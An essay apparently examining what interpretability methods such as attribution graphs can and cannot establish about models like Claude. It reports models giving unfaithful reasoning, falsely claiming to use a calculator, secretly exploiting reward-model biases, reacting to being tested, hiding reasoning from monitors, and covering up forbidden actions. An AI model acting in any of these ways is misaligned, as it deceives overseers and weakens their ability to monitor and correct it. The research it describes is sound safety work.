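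Sometimes a proposed chain also predicts how a model will behave on new prompts, so a researcher can test it without changing the activations. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a calculation that used the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly, and told it the answer a person had got by hand. According to the graph, Haiku worked backwards from that answer to an intermediate value that would produce it, while its written reasoning presented the value as the result of a calculation. If so, suggesting a different answer should change the reasoning, and it consistently did. On a problem with the square root of 0.64, which Haiku could solve, it gave the correct answer whatever the person suggested.

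### Claims that something is absent

A claim that a model has no other route to an answer, or no hidden aim, requires an account that leaves out nothing important. Graphs leave out attention patterns, inactive features and whatever the error nodes contain, so they can't establish such a claim.

Lindsey and colleagues run into this difficulty when they ask for the same cosine without suggesting an answer. Haiku writes that it used a calculator, which it doesn't have, and the graph shows no evidence of a real calculation. They take this as a sign that the model was guessing, but acknowledge that it could be doing computations they can't see. For example, it might have learned that the cosine of a random number is most often close to 1 or −1 and favour digits accordingly.

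A missing route can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Haiku began to comply with a disguised harmful request, then refused at the start of its second sentence with the word "However". The graph included features for the start of a new sentence. When the researchers set these to zero with attention frozen, Haiku mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly. When they let attention respond, Haiku went on complying. The features therefore help to bring about the refusal, but someone who saw only the frozen result would conclude that they affect only its wording.

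The most relevant example of a model with a hidden aim is one that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit known biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to keep this secret. One such bias was a preference for answers that follow any requested poem with a rhyme about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model and found features for the biases. Suppressing them lowered the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

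Yet the same model also tended to recommend chocolate in recipes, and the strongest paths to those recommendations didn't involve the bias features. A researcher who had found the features for the hidden aim would still have missed most of what produced this behaviour. The team also knew what it was looking for, and finding a planted aim is much easier than establishing that a model has none. Lindsey and colleagues say that failing to find problems using their methods would justify only a "very modest update" towards thinking a model safe.

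Developers do claim that something is absent from a model, but on other grounds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers. It gives four arguments: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular training these models received, and the results of the alignment assessment. None of these is a complete account of the models' mechanisms. The conclusion is a judgement of probability, which is appropriate when nobody can list everything a model computes.

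### Claims about every prompt

An attribution graph covers one prompt, so a general claim has to draw on many prompts or on the structure of the weights. The hidden-aim study, for example, claimed that the model represents the reward models' biases whenever it acts as an assistant. The main feature was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tested, and in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. We can therefore be fairly confident that the feature is active in at least 97% of conversations like these, but not that it influences the answer in all of them. To show that, the researchers would have had to intervene in many conversations, and they report detailed interventions for three.

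A feature can be active in every language tested and still matter much more in some than in others. In the antonym study, Haiku was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt made Haiku give a synonym in each language, which is strong evidence for a shared mechanism. The switch worked only when the synonym features were set to about four times their usual activity, so even here the model was some way from its normal states.

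Feature splitting makes it hard to recognise a general mechanism, because two prompts may use the same mechanism through different features. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that a model finding a rhyme for "bent" uses features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es", as well as features for the rhyme itself. They can't tell whether the model combines several rough clues or the transcoder has split one cleaner representation.

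Kantamneni and colleagues offer a rival account of addition, meant to cover all prompts from the start. They present evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with operations like those of trigonometry. According to the joint account, researchers usually discover such structure by studying many related prompts together. An explanation based on the lookup-table features in attribution graphs could be right about each sum and still miss the general method.

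### If the explanation agreed completely

In 2019, before circuit tracing, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against using simple models to explain opaque ones where the stakes are high. She reasoned that an explanation agreeing with the original on everything would be the original, and nobody would need the opaque model. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong somewhere, and people who rely on it can't tell where. She recommended building models that people can read from the start.

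The logic circuit for the equality task is a counterexample to the first part as stated, because it is exact about everything it covers and still isn't the network. But Rudin's practical point still holds, since anyone who had the circuit would no longer need the network. No one has anything like that for Haiku. A graph explains why one word followed one text, and it couldn't be used to generate another poem.

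Rudin's other point applies to the full replacement model, which often predicts a different word from the original. It has less force against the rhyme claim, because the replacement model only supplied the hypothesis and the researchers tested that hypothesis on Haiku. The objection still applies to any part of the account that rests on the graph alone, such as the precise order in which the sound "it" leads to the word "rabbit". Researchers can also test for planning without a transcoder. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, call the Haiku study qualitative and propose much simpler techniques, which they apply to rhyming and to answering questions.

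The philosophers Will Fleisher and Emily Sullivan offer a different defence. They point out that scientists often explain things with models they know to be false in places, called idealisations. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, but it still explains why pressure rises in a sealed container when it is heated, because the molecules' size and attraction hardly matter there. On this view, an explanation of an AI model may contain falsehoods as long as they don't distort the pattern it is meant to show. Sullivan adds that one has to check this for each method, since some simplifications are merely misleading.

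The rabbit graph partly passes such a check. It inaccurately treats errors as constant and attention as frozen, and the cross-layer transcoder may have merged some of the model's steps. The graph still predicted where an intervention would work and roughly what it would do to the ending.

But frozen attention is a larger distortion here than it looks. The graph assumes that the model attends back to the line break at the right moment. In Qwen, the features for nearing the end of a line control much of this attention. A graph that omits this step may be enough to explain which words were on the shortlist, but it can't explain when the model uses the shortlist or predict what would happen in a poem with a different layout.

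Physicists also know that the gas law fails when a gas is close to condensing, and can calculate the size of the error. But researchers using attribution graphs can't yet say in advance which prompts will give a good graph, and must find out by trying. The idealisation defence can't support claims that the production model lacks something, because an idealisation leaves things out on purpose.

### Audits and system cards

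Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, reporting the tests done before release. Several of the cards describe work on the model's internals. In late 2025, Anthropic investigated isolated cases in which Claude Opus 4.5 had deceived by omission. It monitored feature activations and sampled text from the model in roles other than the assistant. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites as an influence on his team's direction Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested.

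In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists attribution graphs among the methods it tried as practical tools in the alignment assessment, along with sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also mention attribution graphs as one of the independent checks on their natural language autoencoders.

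Researchers have since begun to get some of their hypotheses from those autoencoders instead. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions of its activations indicated that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to malformed training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Once investigators have found the faulty data, it matters little whether the tool they used describes the model's real parts.

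The same method helped an automated auditor find the cause of misalignment that had been deliberately trained into a model, even without access to the training data. But its descriptions can include made-up details, such as the name of a specific king when the text mentions only the dynasty. Investigators therefore look for themes that recur over neighbouring words and confirm them by other means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives ease of reading as a reason for the new method, since the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are complex and need interpretation.

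Anthropic has used other tools to answer narrower questions. It ran emotion probes on Claude Mythos Preview while asking the model about its circumstances. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it scored transcripts of automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the procedure, in which an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal states to review each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect an internal state to a concrete choice by the model. By this measure, the model treated the situation as a test, and this affected a substantive choice, in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

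That is a causal claim about thousands of words of behaviour, so it is more ambitious than the claim about the rabbit. Seeing "this is a test" in the readouts just before a cautious action is some evidence that one led to the other. It would be stronger evidence if suppressing the state changed the action. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* makes a similar criticism of the card, which it says offers little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect that awareness of being tested has on the model's behaviour.

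Anthropic's overall risk judgements have depended more on events than on any account of mechanisms. It rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In September 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

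### From full decomposition to present-day safety

Anthropic also refers to these incidents when explaining why its interpretability research has changed direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also begun research that describes the model's cognition at different levels of abstraction.

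One reason is that reading what models write may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. If more of the reasoning happens internally, monitors have to inspect the activations.

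Another reason is to investigate what has already gone wrong. Claude and other AI models have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted and which parts of the context influenced it. Because these questions are about particular events, a team can often answer them without a full list of the model's parts.

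Researchers at Google DeepMind had made a similar move a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) describe shifting from ambitious reverse engineering to solving problems that matter directly for the safe development of advanced AI. They want to judge their progress by measurable results on those problems.

Neither change of priorities shows that full decomposition is impossible, or that transcoder features aren't parts of a model, since a team may leave a long project for an urgent one without having found evidence against the first. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues already expected to replace their method, which they described as a stepping stone, and thought cross-layer transcoders were probably not the best long-term abstraction for understanding models.

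In the joint account from the same year, researchers from both companies compared the field to biology, which has separate models for molecules, body systems and whole ecosystems. An ecologist can predict how a rabbit population will respond to a new predator without knowing the chemistry of a rabbit's cells. Newer tools offer descriptions of this coarser kind. The J-lens, for example, translates the state of a middle layer into words the model might go on to say. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version that shows the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably. It fits a separate map to each cluster of activations and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings.

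A description such as "the model took this for a test" can be correct without mentioning any neuron or feature. But it must predict what the model would have done if it had not taken the situation for a test, and checking that prediction requires the same kind of intervention as changing the planned word at the end of a line of verse.
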